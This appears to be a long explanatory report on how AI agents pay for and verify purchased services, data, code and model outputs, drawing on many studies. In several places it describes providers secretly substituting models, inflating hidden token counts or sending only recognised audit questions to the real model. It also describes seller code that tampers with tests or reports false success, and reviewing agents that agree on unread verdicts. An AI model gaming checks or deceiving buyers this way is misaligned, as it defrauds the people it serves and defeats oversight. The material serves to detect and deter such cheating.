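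A402 handled up to 2,875 requests a second on one large server, and each request took about 350 milliseconds. The service was simulated with a fixed delay of 200 milliseconds, and the network delays were simulated too. A real language model would usually take much longer, so these figures mainly show that the payment adds little delay.

The saving in fees depends on how often the buyer returns to the same seller. On Ethereum, opening and closing a channel took 83,687 units of gas, the measure of computation that determines the fee. x402 took 22,580 units once, plus 23,530 for each payment. A channel costs 1.8 times as much as x402 for a single request, but becomes cheaper with the third request to the same seller. A buyer that uses many sellers can put one deposit in the vault and open channels from it without using the blockchain. Depositing and withdrawing take 51,336 units in total.

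All this assumes the enclaves work. Li and colleagues exclude hardware flaws and information leaks from their analysis, although published attacks have forged attestations on both Intel and AMD machines. A seller that could forge an attestation might collect payment for work it never did. Many existing web services don't run in enclaves, so their sellers would have to move them. The buyer also still pays if the agreed program gives a wrong answer.

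### Escrow, small slices or a trusted platform

With ordinary escrow, a third party or a contract holds the buyer's money until someone approves the delivery. When the product is information, the buyer alone shouldn't decide, because they could reject a dataset, get a refund and keep a copy. Using an independent evaluator, or a test both sides agreed on beforehand, removes this temptation.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for trade between agents, points out that an escrow contract can work exactly as designed and still pay for poor work because an authorised evaluator approved it. None of the 12 systems and standards in the survey fully met its requirement for preventing this. Seven met it only under extra conditions, and five, including x402, didn't meet it. In two of the escrow designs, ACP and ERC-8183, a seller whose work meets the terms also has no assured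 way to get it accepted if the evaluator refuses to act.

Paying in small slices, as when a seller sells in stages, needs no evaluator and limits either side's loss to about one slice. More slices reduce that loss but add costs. Suppose the whole purchase costs *P*, each slice costs *c* to pay for and check, and there is a chance *q* that the seller will take the payment for one slice and disappear. With *n* slices, the buyer's expected cost is

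*n* × *c* + *q* × *P*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(*q* × *P*/*c*). *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* uses the same kind of formula to decide how often a seller of streamed text should collect payment.

Suppose a dataset is priced at $50,000, there is a 10% chance that the seller will disappear after being paid for a slice, and each slice costs 50 cents to pay for and check. The buyer's expected costs are lowest with 100 slices of $500 each, at $50 for payments and checks and $50 lost to cheating. Slicing works well for a price feed, where each day's data is useful by itself. It works less well if the buyer needs the complete dataset, because the seller can demand more money for the last slice, or if a few records contain most of the value, because the buyer can stop buying once it has them.

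A trusted platform takes money from buyers, pays sellers, and can refund buyers or remove dishonest sellers. It also makes small payments cheap by combining them. At the card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, adding $20 to an account costs 88 cents in fees. That $20 buys about 667 answers at three cents each, so the card fee is about 0.13 cents per answer, before the platform's own charge. Network fees on Base average about 0.16 cents per x402 payment, based on totals reported by Wang and colleagues.

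In return, the platform, such as a routing service that connects agents to models, usually sees every question and answer, and it can overcharge. TrustedARI, the routing design by a separate team also named Li and colleagues, hides the replies from the router but still lets it bill for usage. The agent reports the usage figure in the provider's encrypted reply and proves that it copied the figure correctly. The proof covers only the part of the reply that contains the figure, so producing it is about 28 times as fast as with the method the researchers used for comparison. The proof prevents the agent from underreporting its usage, but both sides have to trust the provider's figure.

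| Arrangement | What the buyer can lose | What the seller can lose | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays first | The full price | Nothing | Large purchases from strangers |
| Small slices | About one slice | About one slice | Answers that can't be divided |
| Contingent payment | Fees and waiting time | Fees and the cost of the proof | Content that no program can test |
| A402 | Little, if the enclaves hold | Little, if the enclaves hold | One-off purchases; services outside enclaves |
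| Escrow with an evaluator | The price, if the evaluator wrongly approves | The payment, if the evaluator wrongly refuses | Purchases worth less than the evaluation |
| Trusted platform | Its balance, if the platform fails | Unpaid earnings, if the platform fails | Questions that the platform shouldn't see |

For a three-cent answer, the buyer should normally pay first, either through x402 or from a platform balance. If 10% of sellers took the money and sent nothing, the expected loss would be 0.3 cents, too little to justify spending 7 cents on a contract to prevent it. Slicing doesn't help either, because with a payment cost of 0.16 cents, the formula gives 1.4 slices, and one payment is slightly cheaper than two. The buyer is also better placed to go first because it can limit how many three-cent risks it takes with new sellers, while a seller that delivers first could face any number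 of requests from buyers who never pay. An agent that regularly sends many requests to the same seller could save on fees with a payment channel.

For a $50,000 dataset that the buyer needs all at once, escrow with an independent evaluator is the better choice. A 1% fee, or $500, is worth paying if escrow prevents a total loss in more than one sale in a hundred. Contingent payment would avoid the evaluator, and even a $10 network fee would be trivial at this price, but the size of the calculation to be proved is a serious obstacle. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it grew by about 1,400 conditions for each extra byte. At that rate, a 10-megabyte dataset would need about 14 billion conditions, roughly 100,000 times as many as their largest test.

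Before the buyer puts the $50,000 into escrow, the seller should commit to the dataset, and the two should agree on the tests, how to choose the rows to check, and who decides if they disagree. They also need a deadline for the evaluator and a replacement in case the evaluator doesn't respond.

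## Checking code, data and model outputs

An escrow can hold the buyer's money until a check is complete, but checks cost money. If checking a three-cent answer costs ten cents, the buyer can't afford to check every answer. It can instead check a few at random and make cheating cost the seller more than it saves.

### How many sales to audit

Suppose honest work costs the seller *c*, the buyer pays *P*, and the seller has locked up a deposit *F*. The buyer audits a sale with probability *q*, and an audit detects junk with probability *d*. A seller caught sending junk refunds the price and loses the deposit. Honest work earns the seller *P* − *c*. Junk costs nothing to make and earns *P* − *qd*(*P* + *F*) on average. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

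*qd*(*P* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

If *c* is 2 cents, *P* is 3 cents and *d* is 0.8, then without a deposit the buyer must audit at least 2/(0.8 × 3) = 83% of sales. A 17-cent deposit lowers this minimum to 12.5%. If each audit costs 10 cents, the deposit reduces the average audit cost from 8.3 cents to 1.25 cents per sale.

One deposit can't cover many sales at once. If a seller has 100 open sales and a single 17-cent deposit, sending junk to every buyer saves it $2. With 12.5% of sales audited, it can expect to refund about 30 cents and lose the deposit, which leaves it $1.53 ahead. The seller should therefore have to post a separate deposit for each open sale, or $17 in all.

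Some cheating is harder to detect than sending junk. Suppose switching to a cheaper model saves the seller only 1.5 cents, but an audit catches the switch 30% of the time. The buyer must then audit 25% of sales. The audit rate must be high enough to deter whichever cheat saves the seller the most relative to its chance of detection.

Audits can also condemn honest work. If this happens with probability *f*, the condition becomes

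*q*(*d* − *f*)(*P* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

With *f* at 5%, the audit rate rises from 12.5% to 13.3%. Wrongful penalties cost an honest seller an average of *fc*/(*d* − *f*), or 0.13 cents a sale. A larger deposit doesn't change this average, because each penalty is bigger but audits are proportionally rarer. If *f* is above about 27%, the loss exceeds the seller's one-cent profit and honest sellers leave.

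Audits deter cheating but don't prevent honest mistakes. A seller that does all the promised work and is right 80% of the time still sends a wrong answer in one sale out of five. The contract should therefore state whether the seller loses its deposit for skipping the work or for being wrong.

### Why buyers stop auditing

Once audits have deterred cheating, each one costs the buyer money and finds nothing. The buyer is tempted to stop auditing, and sellers who expect this will cheat again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random whether to audit or cheat, and the seller cheats just often enough to make an audit worth its cost.

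Suppose the buyer keeps the refund and the forfeited deposit, and cares only about the money it recovers. If an audit costs ten cents, the seller cheats in 10/(0.8 × 20) = 62.5% of sales. If the deposit goes to someone else, an audit can recover at most 3 cents, so the buyer never audits and the seller always cheats. But a buyer that keeps the deposit can profit by accusing honest sellers of cheating.

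The buyer can solve this by committing to random audits in advance:

1. The buyer pays an independent auditor 1.25 cents for every sale, whether or not the auditor checks it.
2. Once the seller has delivered, the two sides combine secret random numbers, as they would to choose rows from a dataset. The result decides whether this sale is one of the one in eight to audit.
3. The contract holds the deposit until the draw rules out an audit or the auditor reports.

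Neither side controls the draw, and the buyer saves nothing by skipping an audit it has already paid for. The auditor now has a reason to skip the work, but the buyer can test the auditor by occasionally submitting files it knows are bad. The auditor's report should identify the order, the file and the test. Sun and colleagues, in their survey of trade between agents, call such a record a verification receipt. Payment should depend on this receipt, so that a pass for one file can't release the money for another.

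### Testing code

A buyer can run code to see whether it works. With tests like those in Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment, nobody has to judge the result.

A buyer usually shows the seller some tests to make clear what it wants, and hides others so that the seller can't pass by storing the right outputs. Hidden tests become less useful each time a seller tries them. If a faulty program has a 10% chance of passing, a seller that submits 20 different faulty versions has an 88% chance that at least one passes. The buyer can charge for each attempt, reveal only whether it passed, and use new tests each time.

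New tests are easy to generate when the buyer can state the properties every correct output must have. For a sorting program, the buyer can make up any list, run the program on it, and check that the output is in order and contains the same items. The buyer can also compare a fast program's outputs with those of a slow program it trusts.

A seller may tamper with the tests instead of passing them. Code that runs in the same process as the testing program may be able to change the expected results or report success and exit. The buyer should therefore run the code in one place and compare the outputs in another.

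The buyer should first run new code in isolation, such as in a virtual machine that has no network access and contains no real passwords or customer data. The buyer can plant fake passwords there and record whether the program looks for them.

Passing these tests doesn't rule out something harmful, whether put there deliberately or by mistake. A program may behave well until a certain date or until it finds a network connection, or it may misbehave only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. Testing a billion inputs a second for a year would cover 0.17% of the possible numbers.

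Permanent restrictions can limit the damage from whatever the tests missed. A program that converts currencies, for example, never needs access to customer files. The buyer should also keep a hash of the version it tested and stop the program from downloading new parts. Otherwise the buyer may run code it never tested.

### When checking is far cheaper than finding

Some results take much less computation to check than to produce. Suppose a seller claims that *C* is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*. Ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check such a claim by multiplying both sides of *AB* = *C* by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes about three million steps. Each check misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty checks reduce the risk to about one in a million and take 6% as many steps as the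 multiplication.

A buyer that can check every result this reliably doesn't need a deposit from the seller. When *q* and *d* are both 1 and *F* is zero, the audit condition reduces to *P* ≥ *c*, and an honest seller won't accept a price below *c* anyway.

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the same idea to the safety of programs:

1. The buyer publishes a safety rule, such as "the program never reads memory outside the area it receives".
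2. The seller writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The buyer's computer works out from the program's code exactly what the proof must establish.
4. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the ones before it. If the proof passes, the buyer can run the program.

The seller does the hard work of finding a proof that the program satisfies a given rule, such as memory safety, and the buyer can check it without trusting the seller. If someone alters the program before it reaches the buyer, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still satisfies the rule. The proof covers only that rule, so a memory-safe program can still give wrong answers.

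Proofs can also show that a program gives the right output, if someone can define "right" precisely. The definition is easy to get wrong. If the buyer of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, so the buyer must also require the output to contain the original items.

Song's system for proving model outputs comes with 696 definitions, theorems and other declarations in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each proof. None of them uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A buyer of such proofs should check for placeholders, extra assumptions and claims the proofs don't cover. Song still lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version as open.

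### Checking data

A dataset's buyer rarely has a list of correct records to compare it with, but can look up a random sample of its records in an independent source. If each lookup costs ten cents, checking 60 records costs $6, which is sensible for a $1,000 dataset but not for a $1 dataset.

A random sample can easily miss duplicates. If an agent has access to the whole dataset, in an enclave or while the money is in escrow, it should hash every row and count the repeats exactly.

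Counting exact duplicates misses copies that have been reworded. Andrei Broder's 1997 method for finding near-copies breaks each text into short overlapping phrases, turns each phrase into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals the number of distinct phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases that appear in either text. If that overlap is 80%, about 80 out of 100 hash functions will give a match.

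Sellers can also pad a dataset with text or records invented by a language model. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-made rows and 5% of genuine ones. If it flags 13.5% of the dataset, the share of filler is about

(13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10%.

The detector is less reliable for individual rows, since a third of those it flags here are genuine. Its error rates may also change if the seller uses a newer model or edits the text. Looking up factual records gives better evidence than the detector, because a person can invent records too.

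The most direct check on training data is whether it improves the buyer's results. The buyer trains its model with and without the data and compares the two versions on test cases that neither the model nor the seller has seen. Suppose that on 1,000 cases, the new data corrects 60 errors and introduces 30, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the data made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. With only 100 cases, the same 3-point gain, from six errors corrected and three introduced, would occur by chance about one time in four.

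If each correct prediction is worth 5 cents and the buyer will make 20,000 predictions, a gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy is worth $30. The gain may be smaller or absent on another task.

A seller that knows the held-out cases can put their answers in the data, so the buyer should choose the cases after the seller has committed to the dataset. The buyer should also test whether adding the same amount of ordinary data helps just as much. Testing more datasets raises the risk of buying a worthless one by chance. If a buyer tests 20 worthless datasets and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, it has a 64% chance of buying at least one.

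### Did the promised model run?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. It found 17, which 187 research papers had used, and tested 24 services from three of the resellers. A fingerprinting tool asked each service set questions and compared its answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 services, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

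In a controlled test, the tool wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. Another test, which compared the overall distribution of answers, missed 18.67% of substitutions.

Ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect that a seller has substituted another model if the two models score similarly. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A service can also have the correct model fingerprint and still perform worse than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for the official service.

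Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account. Their classifier labelled 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

A seller can make detection harder by switching models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this when the model's weights are public:

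1. The buyer collects answers to 200 ordinary questions.
2. It runs the advertised model over each answer to measure how surprising the text is to that model.
3. It adjusts for the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, so that the answers are as surprising on average as they should be. This allows for honest differences in settings.
4. It counts the answers that are still far too surprising and compares the total with a limit. The limit comes from running the real model under many honest settings.

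When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and scoring them took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. At $2.50 an hour for the chip, an audit costs at most about 49 cents, or 0.005 cents per purchase when spread over 10,000 purchases.

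A different approach, called IRIS, asks a model for random digits or coin flips, because each model deviates from randomness in its own way. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) use a small pilot to work out how many requests an audit needs. They estimate the share of answers that come from a substitute model with the same formula as for filler in a dataset. If 2% of the real model's answers look unusual, 42% of the substitute's do, and 14% of the answers the buyer receives do, the substitute's share is (14 − 2)/(42 − 2) = 30%.

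The method detected a 30% switch 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms, for pairs of models it could tell apart well enough. It also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. The researchers attribute these to software and to quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A failed statistical test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough by itself to justify taking a seller's deposit.

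Providers can also evade tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that recognises audit questions and sends only those to the real model. Requests for random digits, for example, are easy to recognise. A buyer can avoid this by applying the *API-TAIL* test to answers it bought for its own use, since the test needs only one answer to each question.

### Re-running, enclaves and proofs

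A buyer that has the model's weights can check a purchased output by re-running the model, but the outputs may differ even if the seller was honest. *DiFR* cites a case in which the same model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, with no random sampling. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how a server groups its requests, had changed some of the tokens the model produced. *EigenAI* (2026) eliminated this variation between two machines with the same type of chip, and their outputs matched exactly in all 10,000 runs. A different type of chip still gave slightly different numbers.

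*DiFR* describes a method that tolerates rounding. The buyer and seller share a seed, a number that determines every random choice. The model scores each possible next token (a word or part of one), adds a random amount calculated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The buyer recalculates the totals and measures how far the seller's token falls below the buyer's top choice. More than 98% of tokens match when the seller is honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

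The buyer already has the finished text, so it can process many tokens at once, typically 3 to 5 times as fast as the seller wrote them. If writing the answer cost the seller 2 cents, checking it costs the buyer 0.4 to 0.7 cents. Auditing 12.5% of sales then costs less than 0.1 cents per sale on average.

Song points out that customers of closed models can't do this, because they don't have the weights, the full hidden prompt or the seed. They need the provider's help, for example by running the model in a secure enclave on a graphics chip. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested this with a small model and found that it reduced throughput by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 requests at once. Song objects that enclaves tie the check to particular chips.

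The provider could instead commit to its internal calculations and reveal a few of them for checking. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that this adds about 1% to the work of running the model but doesn't prove the whole computation was correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that such checks rely on models with different outputs also having different internal calculations. A substitute model that behaves almost like the original is therefore probably hard to detect.

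Full proofs give stronger evidence but take much more computation to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that they also don't hide the customer's prompt from the provider. Systems that allow for ordinary rounding can miss some cheating. In Song's system, a provider could skip parts of a long text that the model barely attends to. For one model, this could save at most 34–55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

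| Method | What the buyer needs | Reported cost | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test (*API-TAIL*) | Public weights | Under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes on a graphics chip per 200 answers | A 10% switch, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |
| Re-running with a shared seed (*DiFR*) | Weights, full prompt and seed | A fifth to a third of the cost of writing the answer | 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens |
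| Enclave on a graphics chip | The provider's cooperation | 3–15% of throughput | Any change to the agreed program, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Commitment with a few openings (*TensorCommitments*) | The provider's cooperation | About 1% more computation | Many substitutions, but not every error |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Song) | The provider's cooperation | 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a very small model; about 10 milliseconds to check | Cheating above an agreed limit |

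### Were the billed tokens used?

Even when a provider runs the right model, it may overstate how many tokens the model used. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which has four tokens if "Morocco" is a single token but six if it is split into three. A provider that reports six tokens instead of four charges 50% more for the same text.

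Their audit estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported to get a difference, *E*. The audit starts a running score at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + *λE* for each output, where *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts to *E*. It flags the provider when the score passes 20. For an honest provider, *E* averages zero, so the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

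If a provider adds two tokens to every output and *λ* is 0.05, the score grows by 10% with each output and passes 20 after 32 outputs. In the paper's experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 outputs. The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each token, which it can calculate for an open-weight model but must obtain from the provider for a closed one.

Hidden reasoning tokens are even harder to audit because the customer never sees them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider can defeat token audits that rely on the provider's own evidence, including the one just described. In the worst case, a provider could inflate hidden token counts by an average of 1,469% without detection.

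Checking the arithmetic on a bill is easier. Lin and colleagues compared each gateway's charges with its reported token use multiplied by its published prices. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. One of the eight had reported 82% more output tokens than the official service for the same questions. It may have given longer answers, run a different model or overstated the count, and checking the arithmetic can't show which.

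A broker that passes an agent's calls to a provider can also commit fraud using only genuine receipts. Suppose the agent makes two calls, costing 1 cent and 4 cents. The broker leaves out the first receipt, lists the second twice, and charges 8 cents instead of 5. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the broker and provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call. An auditor then matches each record to exactly one receipt. The provider can send its records straight to the auditor, which reveals any calls the broker left out.

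Receipts that the provider only signs added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds in tests. To check that the token count on a receipt is true, the auditor also needs an enclave or a proof. The provider can commit to the evidence at the time of the call and produce the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to 9 milliseconds.

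### Choosing a check

| Good | Cheapest adequate check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A result with a fast test, such as a matrix product | Test every result | Whether the buyer asked for the right thing |
| Code for a limited task | New hidden tests in isolation, then permanent limits on access | Rare inputs and delayed triggers |
| Code that must never break a stated rule | A machine-checked proof | Anything the rule leaves out |
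| Factual records | A full count of duplicates and a random sample checked against an independent source | Rare errors and records the seller left out |
| Training data | Measured gain on a hidden held-out task, compared with ordinary data | Its value for other tasks |
| Output from an open-weight model | Re-running a random sample with a shared seed | Wrong answers from the right model |
| Output from a closed model | Fingerprinting, with an enclave for larger purchases | Occasional switches; attacks on the hardware |
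| A token bill | Recalculating the total and matching each call to one receipt | False counts of hidden tokens, without an enclave or a proof |

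## Judging answers that no test can settle

Some answers cannot be checked with a hidden test or against an independent record. A buyer can read every word of a legal opinion or a forecast and still be misled, because an answer can be entirely true and leave out something important.

### A true fact without its context

Suppose the research agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the battery factory changed its cathode supplier. A seller knows that the factory's orders from its old supplier stopped in April, which alone would raise the agent's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the factory closed for repairs that month. An agent that knew both facts would put the chance at 20%.

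The probabilities come from an example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh. The buyer must state a probability, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. By their formula for value after inspection, which here compares the new forecast with the old one, news of the halted orders alone is worth

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The orders and the repairs together are worth

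0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

A seller paid by this formula earns seven times as much by not mentioning the repairs. The buyer, meanwhile, ends up worse off than if it had read nothing. If the right figure is 20%, moving from 10% to 40% has a value of

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

A suspicious buyer might learn something from the seller's silence. In the example, the chance would be 50% if the factory had run normally all month, and a seller that knew this would have said so. A buyer that is sure the seller knows the context should therefore treat silence as bad news and settle on 20%. But a buyer seldom knows what a stranger has checked, and the seller can always claim that it never looked.

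### Buying information about the information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the inspecting agent shop for advice about the offers before it chooses among them. In the Information Bazaar, the agent sees only the offers themselves. Here it can also ask the market whether the report on the April orders is worth buying, and another seller can offer the news about the repairs. For a buyer that has already moved to 40%, that news is worth

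0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.09,

so a seller can make money by correcting a misleading offer. The correction may itself be misleading, so the agent can ask about that too.

Successive inspection can lead to a worse choice because the agent uses each piece of advice only for the decision it was bought for, and then forgets it. The paper's example is a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer the agent two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. When the agent asks which of these to buy, another seller tells it that boiling removes the toxins. The agent has forgotten this by the time it picks a meal, so the best it can do is buy the warning about toxins and eat rice.

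Recursive inspection keeps what the agent buys, so it can choose the boiled legumes:

1. The buyer's agent posts its decision, and sellers offer information that bears on it.
2. The agent starts a copy of itself to choose among the offers. The copy posts that choice as a new question, and sellers offer information about the offers.
3. Further copies do the same, down to a fixed depth.
4. The deepest copy has read every offer and chooses first. Each copy above it then chooses, using the offers made up to that point and everything the deeper copies bought.
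5. The agent makes the original decision with everything bought at any level.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before the agent knows what sellers will offer, it expects to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that doesn't let it use advice without paying. With hindsight, it could always have done better by skipping the facts that only helped it choose what to buy.

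The proof assumes an agent that reasons perfectly about probabilities, shares its starting beliefs with everyone else, and knows how likely each possible offer is. It includes the price of information but not the effort of reading it, which rises with every extra level of offers. The proof also treats the offers as fixed, although sellers that understood the procedure might change what they offer. The paper reports no experiment, so it is still an open question whether real language models make better purchases this way.

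### Letting sellers rebut each other

Recursive inspection suits facts that sellers already have. For answers that take new work, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a chain of AI models with the same knowledge. One model answers, and others add to the answer or rebut it until no model has an expected gain from continuing. The buyer then revalues each contribution in light of everything it has read and pays accordingly.

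In the factory example, a model that mentions only the halted orders loses 0.05, because another model can earn 0.09 by adding the repairs. A model that mentions both at the start earns 0.04, so it no longer gains by leaving out the context. In equilibrium, the model that answers first gives the most valuable answer that no other model can profitably rebut, and the others stay silent.

That answer isn't always the best one for the buyer. Suppose a false objection to the correct answer is cheap to make, but refuting it would cost 100 times what the answer is worth. The model that knows the correct answer will keep quiet. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the buyer's loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it.

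### Paying once the truth is known

If the truth comes out later, the buyer can pay for accuracy. The seller states a probability, and the buyer calculates the squared error,

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A seller that believes the chance is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. A rule under which honesty gives the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. Not every reasonable-looking rule is proper. If the buyer used the plain error without squaring it, the same seller would expect an error of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would exaggerate.

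A proper scoring rule also removes the reward for leaving out context. A seller that knows about the repairs expects a squared error of 0.16 if it says 20%, but 0.20 if it says 40%.

Suppose the patching agent buys a forecast of whether the bug is in module A, which it considers equally likely either way, and pays

33.3 cents × (0.25 − squared error).

A seller that does the research and is right 80% of the time receives 7 cents when it is right and pays 13 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 3 cents. If the research costs 2 cents, it keeps 1 cent. A seller that has no information earns nothing by saying 50%, and loses 3 cents on average by pretending to be 80% sure.

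The 0.25 in the formula is the squared error of the buyer's 50% forecast. If everyone already knew that the chance was 10%, a seller could repeat that figure and earn 5.3 cents on average without doing any work. The buyer should therefore replace the 0.25 with the squared error of the forecast it would have made on its own.

When payment waits until the outcome is known, the seller must lock up at least 13 cents to cover a wrong answer. If the outcome takes a year to emerge and money costs the seller 10% a year, locking up that amount costs at least 1.3 cents, which is more than the seller's profit. The seller also has to trust the buyer to pay a year later, unless a contract holds the money.

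Some outcomes also depend on the answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, and so can always make a negative rating match the outcome.

### Paying reviewers to predict each other

Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction for cases where the outcome comes too late or never. Several reviewers assess the same thing, and each reviewer's payment depends on how well its report predicts another reviewer's.

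Suppose half the legal opinions on sale are good and half are poor. A reviewing agent finds a good opinion sound 85% of the time and a poor one sound 45% of the time. Two agents review the same opinion separately. If one finds it flawed, it should still put the probability that the other found it sound at 54%. If the buyer paid the agents only for agreeing, this agent would do best to say "sound".

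Peer prediction avoids this by turning each report into a forecast. If an agent reports "sound", the buyer calculates a 71% chance that the other agent will say "sound" too. If it reports "flawed", the buyer calculates 54%. The buyer then pays the agent for the accuracy of that forecast. Miller and colleagues work through these probabilities with a logarithmic score. With the Brier score and a payment of 10 cents × (1 − squared error), the payments in cents are:

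| Agent's report | Other agent says "sound" | Other agent says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 9.17 | 4.94 |
| "Flawed" | 7.84 | 7.13 |

An agent that found the opinion flawed expects 7.51 cents if it says so and 7.20 if it says "sound". An agent that found it sound expects 7.95 if it says so and 7.64 if it says "flawed". Each agent therefore does best by being honest as long as the other is honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

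The reward for reading the opinion is small, though. An honest agent earns an average of 7.80 cents, while one that says "sound" without reading earns 7.69 if the other agent is honest. If reading costs 0.4 cents, the extra 0.11 doesn't cover it. Miller and colleagues point out that the buyer can multiply all payments by the same number and add or subtract a fixed amount without making honesty less attractive. Multiplying by four and subtracting 28 cents would make reading worthwhile and bring the average payment down to about 3 cents. An agent would then lose about 8 cents whenever it said "sound" and the other said "flawed", so it would have to put down a deposit first.

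The method needs good estimates of the underlying probabilities, which a marketplace could derive from past reviews. It also needs each report to contain everything the reviewer knows that would help predict the other report. Miller and colleagues give the example of an employee who knows what the boss thinks and is tempted to say the same. A reviewing agent that recognised which model the other reviewer was running could likewise report what it expected that model to say.

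When reviews arrive one after another, the last reviewer has nobody left to predict, so it has no reason to be honest, and then neither does the one before it. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last three reviews secret until all three are in, then comparing them with each other.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the buyer to know the probabilities. Each reviewer gives its own verdict and also predicts what share of the reviewers will give each verdict. It earns more if its prediction is accurate and if its verdict turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for a verdict is

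ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one.

In the example, an agent that found the opinion flawed expects 46% of the others to say "flawed", while one that found it sound expects only 29% to say so. Each agent therefore expects the group, on average, to underestimate how common its own verdict is. If a large group honestly reviews a poor opinion, 55% say "flawed" and the average prediction is 37.5%, so that verdict scores 0.38. "Sound" scores −0.30 because 45% choose it when the average prediction was 60.9%. The serum can thus give a minority verdict the higher score if that verdict is more common than the group predicted.

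According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), the original version guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an infinite number of respondents. Later versions work with small groups.

### Why reviewers may agree on nonsense

In the table of payments, two agents that always say "sound" without reading anything earn 9.17 cents each, while honest work earns an average of 7.80. Neither gains by switching to "flawed" alone, which would earn it 7.84. Always saying "flawed" is also an equilibrium, but pays only 7.13. Reviewers can reach such an equilibrium without a secret agreement, and two copies of the same model might well settle on the same answer independently.

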